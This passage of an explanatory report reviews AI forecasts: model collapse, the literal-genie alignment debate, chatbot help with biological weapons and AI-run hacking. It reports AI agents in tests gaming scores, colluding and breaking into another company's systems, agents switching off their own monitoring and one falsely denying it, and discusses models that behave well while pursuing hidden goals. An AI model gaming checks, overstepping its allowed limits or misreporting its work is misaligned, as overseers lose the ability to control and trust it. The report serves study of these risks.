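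It is hard to tell how much of any loss comes from recursive training. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which may make the chatbots' writing more uniform even if people wrote all of the original data. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without machine-written web text and test them on rare material. That would be very expensive at the scale of a leading model.

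### How a correct theorem became a wrong forecast

A diagram in the 2023 preprint shows new data joining the old, a process that, according to its caption, "depicts what happens in real life with the Internet". For the mathematics, however, Shumailov and colleagues used only the data from the latest step. A reader who took the proof together with the diagram would conclude that the web was bound to ruin future models, which the proof did not show.

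The theorem also describes what happens after an unlimited number of rounds, so it supports the claim that collapse is inevitable, but not the press's claim that it would take "a few generations". Schaeffer and colleagues applied the simplest version, in which the model counts words and all the data is replaced each round, to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text. They concluded that developers could train trillions of models before anyone noticed total collapse. This result does not guarantee safety, because real models are not simple word counters and can go wrong faster, as the jackrabbit example shows.

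The prediction that AI text on the web would make new models useless through model collapse has not come true, mainly because it rested on a wrong assumption about how developers use data. Prevention played a smaller part. Shumailov and colleagues urged developers to preserve access to human text, and the warning may have encouraged more careful filtering. But the leading laboratories had already collected large amounts of human text for their own purposes and had strong commercial reasons to keep it. The narrower warning in *Nature*, that indiscriminate training on model output destroys rare content, still holds. A developer who discarded the human data and trained on unchecked model output would have good reason to expect the decline that the theorem describes.

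## The machine that obeys instructions too literally

Stories about genies who ruin wishes by granting them literally are much older than computers. In the 2000s and 2010s, writers on AI safety used the same idea to explain how a powerful machine could cause a disaster without anyone intending harm. Today's language models seldom take instructions that literally. Since 2023, those writers and their critics have argued about what the warning predicted, which determines whether it was wrong.

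### The Outcome Pump and the frozen smile

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and its user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin will come up tails, on average, 99 times for every head.

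In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building. The Pump takes no instructions in English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far from the centre, which makes a reset unlikely. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

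The user could keep adding conditions, because people also care about the mother's health, her state of mind and anyone else who might die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." His claim is about how much information a full description of human values would need. A short goal leaves out most of those values, and a powerful enough search can find outcomes that satisfy the goal but are terrible by every value it omits. The Pump has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anybody. Yudkowsky did not predict in this essay that an AI would misread English, and he gave no dates.

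*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the same problem for a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, that matches what people mean by "happiness". In one of Bostrom's examples, the goal is to make people smile. As John Danaher explained in 2014 for the think tank IEET, the programmers may picture an AI that tells jokes, but the AI could also paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile.

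Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to his book, explains that such failures presuppose an "unprecedentedly competent agent", so he was not describing a chatbot. He also anticipated the objection that such a clever machine would know what people had meant. He answered that it might well know, but its final goal would still be the one its programmers had written rather than the one they intended.

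### What chatbots did instead

Chatbots have turned out to be much better than the genie at interpreting what people mean. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get an elderly relative out of a burning house does not have to specify that the plan shouldn't involve blowing up the house.

The researcher Matthew Barnett built an argument on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023). He wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would "generally follow your intended directions, rather than what you literally said". He was reporting everyday experience, not a controlled test, and GPT-4 has since been superseded. A year later he still thought that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. The agents that OpenAI tested in 2026 provide more recent but odd evidence, because some of them recognised the limits of their tasks while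 breaking those limits.

Part of the reason is how developers train chatbots. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of clues about what people take for granted. Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model rates highly. In the comments on Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese pointed out that the second model starts as a copy of the language model, so it should contain whatever the language model has already learned. Developers therefore don't have to specify, for example, that an explosion is a bad way to rescue someone.

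### Barnett's case against the earlier claims

Barnett aimed his argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and in particular at Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. He called it a caricature of their view to say they had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

An instruction can fail because it does not capture what someone wants, which is a problem of specification, or because whoever receives it does not want to obey. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard in AI, and that GPT-4 had shown specification to be easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

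This is a stronger claim than that GPT-4 understands ethics. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still be no use to its makers if it lied about them or stayed silent. GPT-4 answers when asked whether an outcome is good, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. Developers could therefore ask a later model about any outcome and use its answers as a working substitute for the function that Bostrom's programmer was looking for. Barnett accepted that this would not make an AI pursue good outcomes. He claimed only that it would describe them adequately, and he offered to bet on that claim.

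### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making the machine prefer those outcomes. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because training has more to get exactly right. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might really need the bearings, if anyone could build it, but improving them should not make anybody much more hopeful.

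Soares thought Barnett had misunderstood him. He pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Bensinger did not think MIRI had ever seen having an explicit function to consult as an important part of the problem. But he conceded that MIRI should have been clearer about the importance of inner alignment, meaning whether training gives a system the goal its developers chose.

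Soares also doubted that ordinary people's judgement was in the right form to guide a superintelligent search for the best outcome. A small calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a judge, human or machine, approves every good plan and one in a thousand bad ones. If a system searches a million plans and only 100 are good, the judge will approve those 100 and about 1,000 bad ones, so about 91 per cent of the approved plans will be bad. If half the plans are good, only about 0.1 per cent of the approved ones will be bad.

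Much of the dispute therefore depends on which plans a powerful system would consider. A model trained on human writing mostly generates plans that a person might propose, so a fairly accurate judge is enough. The Outcome Pump selects from every physically possible future, and almost all of those are terrible. Nobody yet knows which of the two a much more capable AI would resemble. Barnett could reply that the calculation also applies to human judges, and that Yudkowsky's essay seemed to require only the judgements already in the user's head.

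Commenters also debated whether preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge. A defender of MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a machine that reasons badly about chemistry will fail at other things too, while a machine with the wrong preferences can be excellent at chemistry. A critic answered that developers control the training, so they can penalise bad choices just as they penalise wrong answers. The defender replied that a system might want something unrelated, such as to calculate digits of pi, and behave well because it had worked out that good behaviour served that aim. Such a system would earn the same rewards as one with the intended goal. This is a real gap in what training can check, but the argument shows only that such a system is possible and gives little evidence of how often training would produce one.

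### Checking the older texts

The record supports MIRI on what a superintelligence would understand. MIRI distinguished between understanding people's intentions and acting on them before GPT-4 existed, so it did not invent the distinction to explain that model away. Bostrom said in 2014 that the machine might know what people meant. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, warned that it was not enough for a system to work out the intended goal, since people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. An older post, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, summarised Yudkowsky's view in the same way, describing an AI that realises its programmers regard its goal as a mistake but pursues it anyway.

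The texts also support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as a serious difficulty of its own. The 2017 agenda called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form. In a talk that year, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Bensinger later explained that the example was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that pursuing it to the utmost does no damage, and was never about language. His explanation fits the talk, but the difficulty he describes is still one of specification.

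But Barnett's quotations prove less than he wanted. The same agenda compared human intentions to pictures of cats, which programmers cannot define by hand but a machine can learn to recognise from examples. MIRI therefore recommended learning values from data, which is roughly how chatbots learned what people usually mean. Barnett concluded that the complexity of human values mostly rules out coding them by hand, and nobody has managed to do so since.

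Barnett also relied on a page from the website Arbital, apparently by Yudkowsky, about a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return that universe's true value. According to the page, this "probably solves the whole problem". But such a function would be far beyond a chatbot that gives sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand so much, since Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he would settle for an AI that reliably doesn't kill everyone.

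The older writers were most clearly wrong about the order of events. Systems that could explain and apply ordinary human intentions arrived while people could still retrain them or switch them off. In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Bensinger had assumed that programmers would have to write the machine's first goals before it understood human values, and that by the time it understood them, it would already be pursuing whatever they had written. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such language ability so early.

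People disagree about how much this helps. One reply in the thread pointed out that a short program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, which would not solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger would be slow and would not know the details, while a language model can have all the information the larger system is acting on. The objection seems right, and having good advice available is an advantage over the situation Bensinger described, though something still has to make the system follow that advice.

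### Cheating on the score

The Outcome Pump resembles the way developers train and test AI more than the way chatbots handle requests. A computer often scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a programming task counts as solved when ten tests pass, a program that just stores the ten expected answers gets full marks, though no customer would want it. The flaw here is in the scoring rule, and the model may fully understand the request.

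This happened on a large scale in tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, which are better known for ending with agents breaking into another company's systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that some agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agents worked together on general-purpose cheats and joined in the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents' written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused their behaviour, but it does show that they were aware of this limit.

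Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time to think. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 198 of the 989 tasks in the test, or 20 per cent, had never been solved by any model before the incident. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a shared message board, so an unsolved task was about 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Hard problems attract more discussion, and a discussion need not be about cheating, so these figures don't measure how often agents cheated. OpenAI nevertheless considered the unsolved tasks a substantial contributor to the misbehaviour.

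One possible reason is that honest work on an impossible task always scores zero, so a trick that succeeds once in a hundred attempts scores more on average. One lesson ITPro lists is that an AI should be allowed to give up. If success scored one point and an honest admission of failure scored a tenth of a point, the trick would score less on average than admitting failure. But the same rule would reward an agent for abandoning any task it had less than a 10 per cent chance of solving, including some it could have solved with persistence.

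OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for its public models, so they provide little evidence of how often a paying customer would see such behaviour. They do weaken the idea that better understanding is enough to prevent it.

### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two failures from much more ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history. While carrying out a repair, it treated this earlier instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another agent, assigned to move a program and match it to a reference version, removed the program's monitoring and then falsely told the user it had not.

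In the case of the alerts, the agent applied the instruction to more than the search, which a strictly literal reader would not have done. The mistake can look like the old genie's because an alert is a kind of message. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, when a careful employee with the same doubt would have asked.

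OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". The false denial is harder to explain this way, although an agent can also make a wrong statement because it has lost track of its own work. Nobody outside the company can tell how common such cases are without knowing how many jobs its agents completed in the same period.

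### Misreading, substitution and overreach

People often describe all of these failures as an AI "doing what you said instead of what you meant", but they have different causes and need different remedies.

| Failure | Who imagined it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading: the system gets the request wrong | Popular versions of the genie story | Apparently uncommon for everyday requests |
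| Substitution: it knows what the person wants but pursues something else | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI | Seen in tests, as cheating on scores |
| Overreach: it goes beyond what the person allowed in order to finish the job | MIRI's 2017 agenda, among others | Seen in routine work, at an unknown rate |

The agenda's example of overreach was a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Switching off an alert is far less serious, but in both cases the system puts its task ahead of a limit. Clearer instructions can fix a misreading, but they help much less with substitution, where the system already has an accurate picture of what people want. Overreach calls for firm limits on what an agent can do without permission.

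An agent that cheats on a test may be pursuing a high score for its own sake, or it may be trying too hard to complete the task its developers set. Its behaviour would look the same either way, but the difference would matter a great deal in a more powerful system.

### What would settle it

The prediction that capable AI would carry out the letter of English requests and ignore their obvious purpose was wrong, because it assumed a mechanism that didn't fit the kind of AI people built. But this was mostly the popular version of the prediction. Barnett recalls it as a common belief around 2015, particularly on the forum LessWrong, and the writers he criticises can show that they meant something else. They claimed that nobody could write human values down by hand, which still stands. They also expected usable knowledge of those values to come too late to help, which looks wrong. Their central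 claim, that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, has not failed and has some support from the tests of 2026. The disaster they linked to it depends on a machine far more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

A controlled experiment could at least separate ignorance from the other causes. Testers could give a model 1,000 tasks with a flaw in the scoring and ask it, in a separate conversation, whether the person who set each task would want it to use the flaw. If the model correctly answers no for 990 tasks but exploits the flaw in 100, misunderstanding can explain at most ten of those exploits. Testers would then repeat this with stronger models, more time, and tasks where the model has no sign that anyone is checking. If exploitation shrank towards zero as understanding improved, that would favour Barnett's optimism. If it stayed level or grew while the models answered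 questions about people's wishes almost perfectly, MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it would look much more important.

Barnett's proposal for specifying values needs a separate test. Developers could train one system to find plans that a language model rates highly, then have people examine the plans with the best ratings. If people also liked those plans, even after a much longer search, the model would be specifying values well, which Bostrom's programmer thought so difficult. If people were appalled by them, the failure would be the same as the Outcome Pump's explosion, with the language model as the faulty measure.

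Participants in the 2023 discussion suggested other signs. Vojta Kovarik thinks that current models care about people's preferences in a sense, but perhaps not robustly. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules without extra filters on inputs or outputs. Soares expected that a model trained only on data through 1990 would fail to invent the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed for telling a superintelligence what to value, though he admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

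## Chatbots and biological weapons

A chatbot that understands what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. In 2023, scientists and company leaders warned that chatbots might soon guide someone without scientific training through making a biological weapon, allowing them to start an outbreak that only experts could have started before. No such attack is known to have happened, but these attacks would be so rare that several years without one were likely even if the warning was right.

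### The warnings of 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest time frame. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots could already fill in some of the difficult steps in a biological attack, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, if progress continued and developers did not put suitable safeguards in place.

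Amodei was forecasting what AI systems would be able to do if nobody put safeguards in place. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop biological weapons within two or three years, but left out that condition.

Other warnings were demonstrations. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. ChatGPT's instructions were accurate, and a colleague took a box with the unassembled parts to a meeting at the White House. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year, chatbots gave advice within an hour on several stages of an attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, people cited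 the exercise as an example of how AI could help someone with no background in science.

### Compared with what?

Critics objected that these demonstrations didn't compare chatbots with other sources. A chatbot adds nothing if people can find the same information just as quickly with a search engine. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) acknowledged that several groups had got dangerous information out of chatbots, but only one study had compared a chatbot with existing sources.

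Researchers call the difference a chatbot makes "uplift". To measure it, they randomly assign people to two groups, one with the internet alone and one with the internet and a chatbot. Everyone does the same task, and experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had the chatbot. If 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 100 succeed with both, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or 1.5-fold.

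The one existing comparison is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by RAND, an American research institute. Fifteen teams of three (Walsh, 2024) acted as attackers, and each had up to 80 hours to write a plan (AI CERTs). Judges rated each plan's viability on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a chatbot scored on average 0.22 points lower than those written with the internet alone, and no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the chatbots of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

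With so few teams, a difference of 0.22 points is weak evidence either way. In a group of five, one plan scoring two points higher would raise the average by 0.4. Mouton also warned, as DailyAI reported, that later models might provide the knowledge that these could not.

OpenAI's own study, published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. All the participants completed five written tasks, which experts marked out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The company added that if it had tested only total accuracy, it would have needed no correction and the difference would have been significant.

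The students' smaller gain is hard to interpret because the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. With about 25 people in each half, the study could also detect only very large effects. OpenAI pointed out that the usual statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but in this field overlooking a real danger may be much worse.

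The participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected. Since biological terrorism has still been rare, OpenAI reasoned that the main obstacle was more likely access to a laboratory or the skill to work in one. This supports the critics, because it suggests that chatbots were supplying information attackers already had. It also means that a written test can't settle the question. Walsh thought both studies should guide future research but shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

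### High scores, and novices in a laboratory

By 2025 the models were much better. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of how to fix practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, and the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it.

Developers responded before anyone had shown that the models could help a novice in practice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution because the model's test results had improved. In July, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that OpenAI thought its new agent might help novices create biological threats. OpenAI then applied its stricter safeguards to GPT-5 too, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

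Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices with roughly the same generation of models, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The chatbots often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which means that many participants used them badly.

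Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours. They worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading chatbots with their safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Beforehand, specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted the results:

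| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to finish | 12% | 27% |
| Finished | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected chatbots to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with them than without them. The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

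They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also got further before they failed, and were more likely to reach any given step for 21 of the 22 steps recorded. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

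One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and can hardly learn from text. That would be reassuring, since a better chatbot would not necessarily overcome it. But a November 2026 reanalysis by the research group SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with choices that people could make on a computer, before any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12, or 21 per cent, finished the task. The participants' notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate among people who started with a sound plan was up to 41 per cent.

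Rodriguez and colleagues report that the chatbots of 2025 made several serious mistakes that those of 2026 no longer make. Nobody can know whether the participants misled by these mistakes would otherwise have completed the remaining hands-on work. But the finding weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, because mistakes that developers have since corrected partly held the novices back.

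### The models of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company judged that the model "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning help that the person could not find anywhere else. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and later narrowed the block to affect about 85 per cent fewer questions. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's risk thresholds, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had also likely crossed one of them, which applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

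If Anthropic is right, Amodei's forecast about capability came true roughly on time. But he runs the company that made the assessment, and it has reasons to look careful and to advertise its models' abilities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a July 2026 investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that another developer, OpenAI, lowered its risk rating for GPT-5 a few months after launch, although its employees kept finding problematic answers.

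When journalists published alarming chatbot answers in 2026, developers replied that many of the tests had used older models, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. They said that newer models would refuse some of the most serious requests, and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do. However, the reassuring RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 also tested models that are now far out of date. Their results may not hold for newer models, which refuse more requests but also know more.

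The objection about practical work has held up better. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites scientists who say that making a viable virus still takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practice. No published trial has tested whether a 2026 model can make up for a novice's lack of practice.

### Known attempts

According to The Decoder, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The company suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

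This shows that people ask chatbots about biological weapons and that the safeguards sometimes failed. It doesn't show how many intended to make one, since curious people, novelists and people testing the chatbot could ask the same questions. A guide that looks easy to follow may also be wrong or fail in the laboratory. OpenAI told no authorities, so there are no police findings to identify the serious cases.

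One criminal case comes closer to the forecast. In 2025, Indian police arrested a doctor accused of planning to attack crowded places with a toxin, and officials reportedly recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history (Inc., citing *The Indian Express*). But a doctor has medical training, and a toxin can't spread from person to person. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT gave him anything he couldn't have found with a search engine.

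In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All were working scientists, and several had links to state programmes. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, and it did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. A separate search of 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases suggest that skilled professionals may get more out of these models than the lone amateur described in the 2023 warnings would.

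As of December 2026, nobody has publicly attributed a completed biological attack to help from AI. Investigators could have missed a small or failed one, especially if it looked like a natural outbreak, but probably not a large one.

### What quiet years can show

If attacks happen at random at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. So after T years without an attack, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year.

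| Years without an attack | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 3 in ten years |
| 30 | 1 in ten years |

Three years without an AI-assisted attack are good evidence against a rate of several a year, but hardly anyone predicted that many. The same three years barely help to choose between the rates that people do argue about. The chance of seeing no attacks in three years is 97 per cent if the rate is one in a hundred years, and 74 per cent if it is one in ten years. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so a reader who began by thinking these two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 57 per cent.

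A serious increase in danger could go undetected for a lifetime. If ten people a year tried to start an outbreak, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, one would succeed every hundred years on average. If chatbots made each attempt four times as likely to succeed, there would be one success every 25 years. That rate could mean several catastrophes in a century, but it would take 75 years without one to rule it out.

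The formula also assumes a constant rate, but the models have changed. Suppose the rate doubles every year as they improve. If it starts at r attacks a year, the expected number over three years is r + 2r + 4r, or 7r. Seeing no attacks in that time rules out only values of r above 3/7, or about 0.43. The rate in the fourth year is 8r, which could be as high as 3.4 attacks a year. If the rate were constant, three years without an attack would limit it to one a year.

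The early years are even weaker evidence if the models could not help at all until they passed some threshold. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. If the danger began six months ago, T is half a year and the limit is six attacks a year. Even this limit assumes that a plot takes no time, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed to finish in eight weeks. Safeguards were also in place during the quiet period, so the absence of attacks doesn't show what would have happened without them.

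Plots and failed attempts would be more informative than successful attacks, because there should be many more of them. If police in several countries began to find amateurs who had got further than amateurs used to, that would be a warning long before anyone died. The public record contains little more than the Indian case.

### An open forecast

It is so far unclear whether this prediction was right. Sceptics can fairly say that the demonstrations of 2023 proved less than their audiences believed, and that the chatbots of 2024 gave at most a small advantage. In the only large laboratory trial, specialists badly overestimated what novices with chatbots would achieve. But the lack of attacks does not prove that the danger was imaginary, and the trial tested 2025 models, so its results can't be applied to those of 2026.

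The evidence supports the warnings about chatbots' capabilities more strongly than the warnings about their consequences. Chatbots now answer hard practical questions better than most specialists, and one leading developer believes its models could give an attacker real help. Nobody has publicly shown that an amateur can use a chatbot to make a working weapon, so claims that this is already possible go beyond the evidence.

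A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would help most. If about 6.6 per cent of people again succeeded with the internet alone, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as last time, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. But a trial that large would teach laboratory skills to hundreds of people. OpenAI kept its 2024 study small because every participant might learn something dangerous.

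## AI hacking, a forecast that looked wrong for years

The forecast that AI would carry out cyberattacks dates from 2018, before the warnings about chatbots and biological weapons. It looked wrong for years, then began to come true in September 2025.

### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecast ran to about February 2023. Its 26 contributors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later warned about GPT-2 and biological weapons.

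Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove the trade-off between how many people attackers can target and how well each attack works. Attackers can easily send the same phishing message to a million people, but nearly everyone ignores it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a message to suit, works better but takes skilled labour. If a machine did the research and the writing, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk. They applied the same reasoning to hacking itself, expecting AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws, help attackers choose targets, and respond when defenders changed something.

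Their most alarming digital scenario was WannaLaugh, an imaginary ransomware program (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each. Even 10 million payments would total 3 billion euros.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be possible within five years. They were firmer about the general trend. Although they knew of no documented attack that used machine learning at the time, they wrote that such attacks were likely "soon" and cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected them within 12 months.

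### The quiet years

When the five years ended, there was still no public record of a large attack run by AI. ChatGPT had just come out, and many people predicted it would let unskilled criminals write advanced malware.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher with long experience of malware, thought the fear that ChatGPT would help novices commit cybercrime was nonsense. In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (MalwareTech, 2023), he argued that ChatGPT was "simply not good at coding". It could write short fragments, but it failed when he tried to combine several parts into a working program, and a novice would not know what had gone wrong. Hutchins also argued that novices didn't need it, because they could already find malware online and phishing emails were never hard to write. He agreed that the models would improve, but expected the filters against misuse to improve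 too. He did think scammers and troll farms might use chatbots to talk to their targets, and some later did.

The evidence at the time supported him. Greenberg reported that the security company Secureworks, in its 2023 threat report, found most of attackers' uses of AI rather elementary. TechRadar's *AI and ChatGPT are scary, according to cybercriminals* reported that researchers at the security company Sophos found only about 100 posts about AI on two criminal forums, compared with 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Kudelski Security, a consultancy, argued that if these tools supercharged attackers, "they'd kind of be supercharged now".

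OpenAI and Microsoft, which had a much better view of attackers, came to a similar conclusion in February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the company had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, fix code and draft phishing messages. The company concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for attacks beyond what people could do with existing tools. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, reported no significant attacks using the models Microsoft monitored. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, so it would probably have noticed a big change in how they worked, though it could have missed attackers who used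 other companies' models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, described attacks on about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets and took private data.

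Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Over ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It called the operation the first documented large cyberattack carried out without much human involvement. The AI sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secrets it had stolen.

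Outside experts doubted the 80 to 90 per cent figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation a "hybrid model" and argued that attackers could be similarly efficient with existing automation. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, thought the individual attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them itself. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no technical traces to look for. Yann LeCun, who had mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

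The exact share depends on Anthropic's own account, but even if the AI did only half of the work, it did far more than the translation and bug-fixing AI was doing in early 2024.

### Claude Mythos Preview

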